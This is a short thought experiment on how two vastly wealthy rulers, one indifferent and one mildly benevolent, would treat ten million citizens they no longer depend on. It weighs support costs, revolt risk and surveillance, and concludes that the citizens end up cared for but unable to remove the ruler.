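A thought experiment separates a ruler's feelings from his needs. Two rulers each have $100 trillion a year and govern 10 million people. Today neither needs anything from his citizens, including their acquiescence. Supporting each population costs $10,000 per person, or $100 billion a year. One ruler is indifferent to his citizens, while the other is mildly benevolent and would pay up to $200 billion a year to keep his alive and well.

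If the people could never threaten either ruler, the indifferent ruler would have no reason to help or hurt them. He might leave alone those who could feed themselves, as long as he did not want their land. The benevolent ruler would support them all, since he values their lives at twice the cost of doing so.

Great wealth makes generosity cheap for a ruler, but it also makes small threats worth spending a lot to remove. Suppose a ruler with an income of $100 trillion a year faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the people find a flaw in his defenses and overthrow him. If being overthrown would cost him ten years' income, the risk costs him $100 billion a year on average. Watching everyone closely would remove the risk for $20 billion a year, so he gains by paying for it. If his income were only $100 billion a year, the same risk would cost him $100 million a year on average, and the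 surveillance would not be worth buying.

The indifferent ruler would pay only for surveillance, unless expelling or killing the people were cheaper, in which case nothing he wants would stop him from doing so. The benevolent ruler would pay $120 billion a year to support people and watch them, because he values their lives at more than that. But he would not let them organize freely unless he valued their freedom at more than $8,000 a person each year, since ending the surveillance would save $20 billion but bring back a risk worth $100 billion. They would live rather like well-treated Gulf citizens, with good hospitals and no way to remove him. If he or an heir came to value their lives at less than $120 billion a year, they could not make him reconsider.
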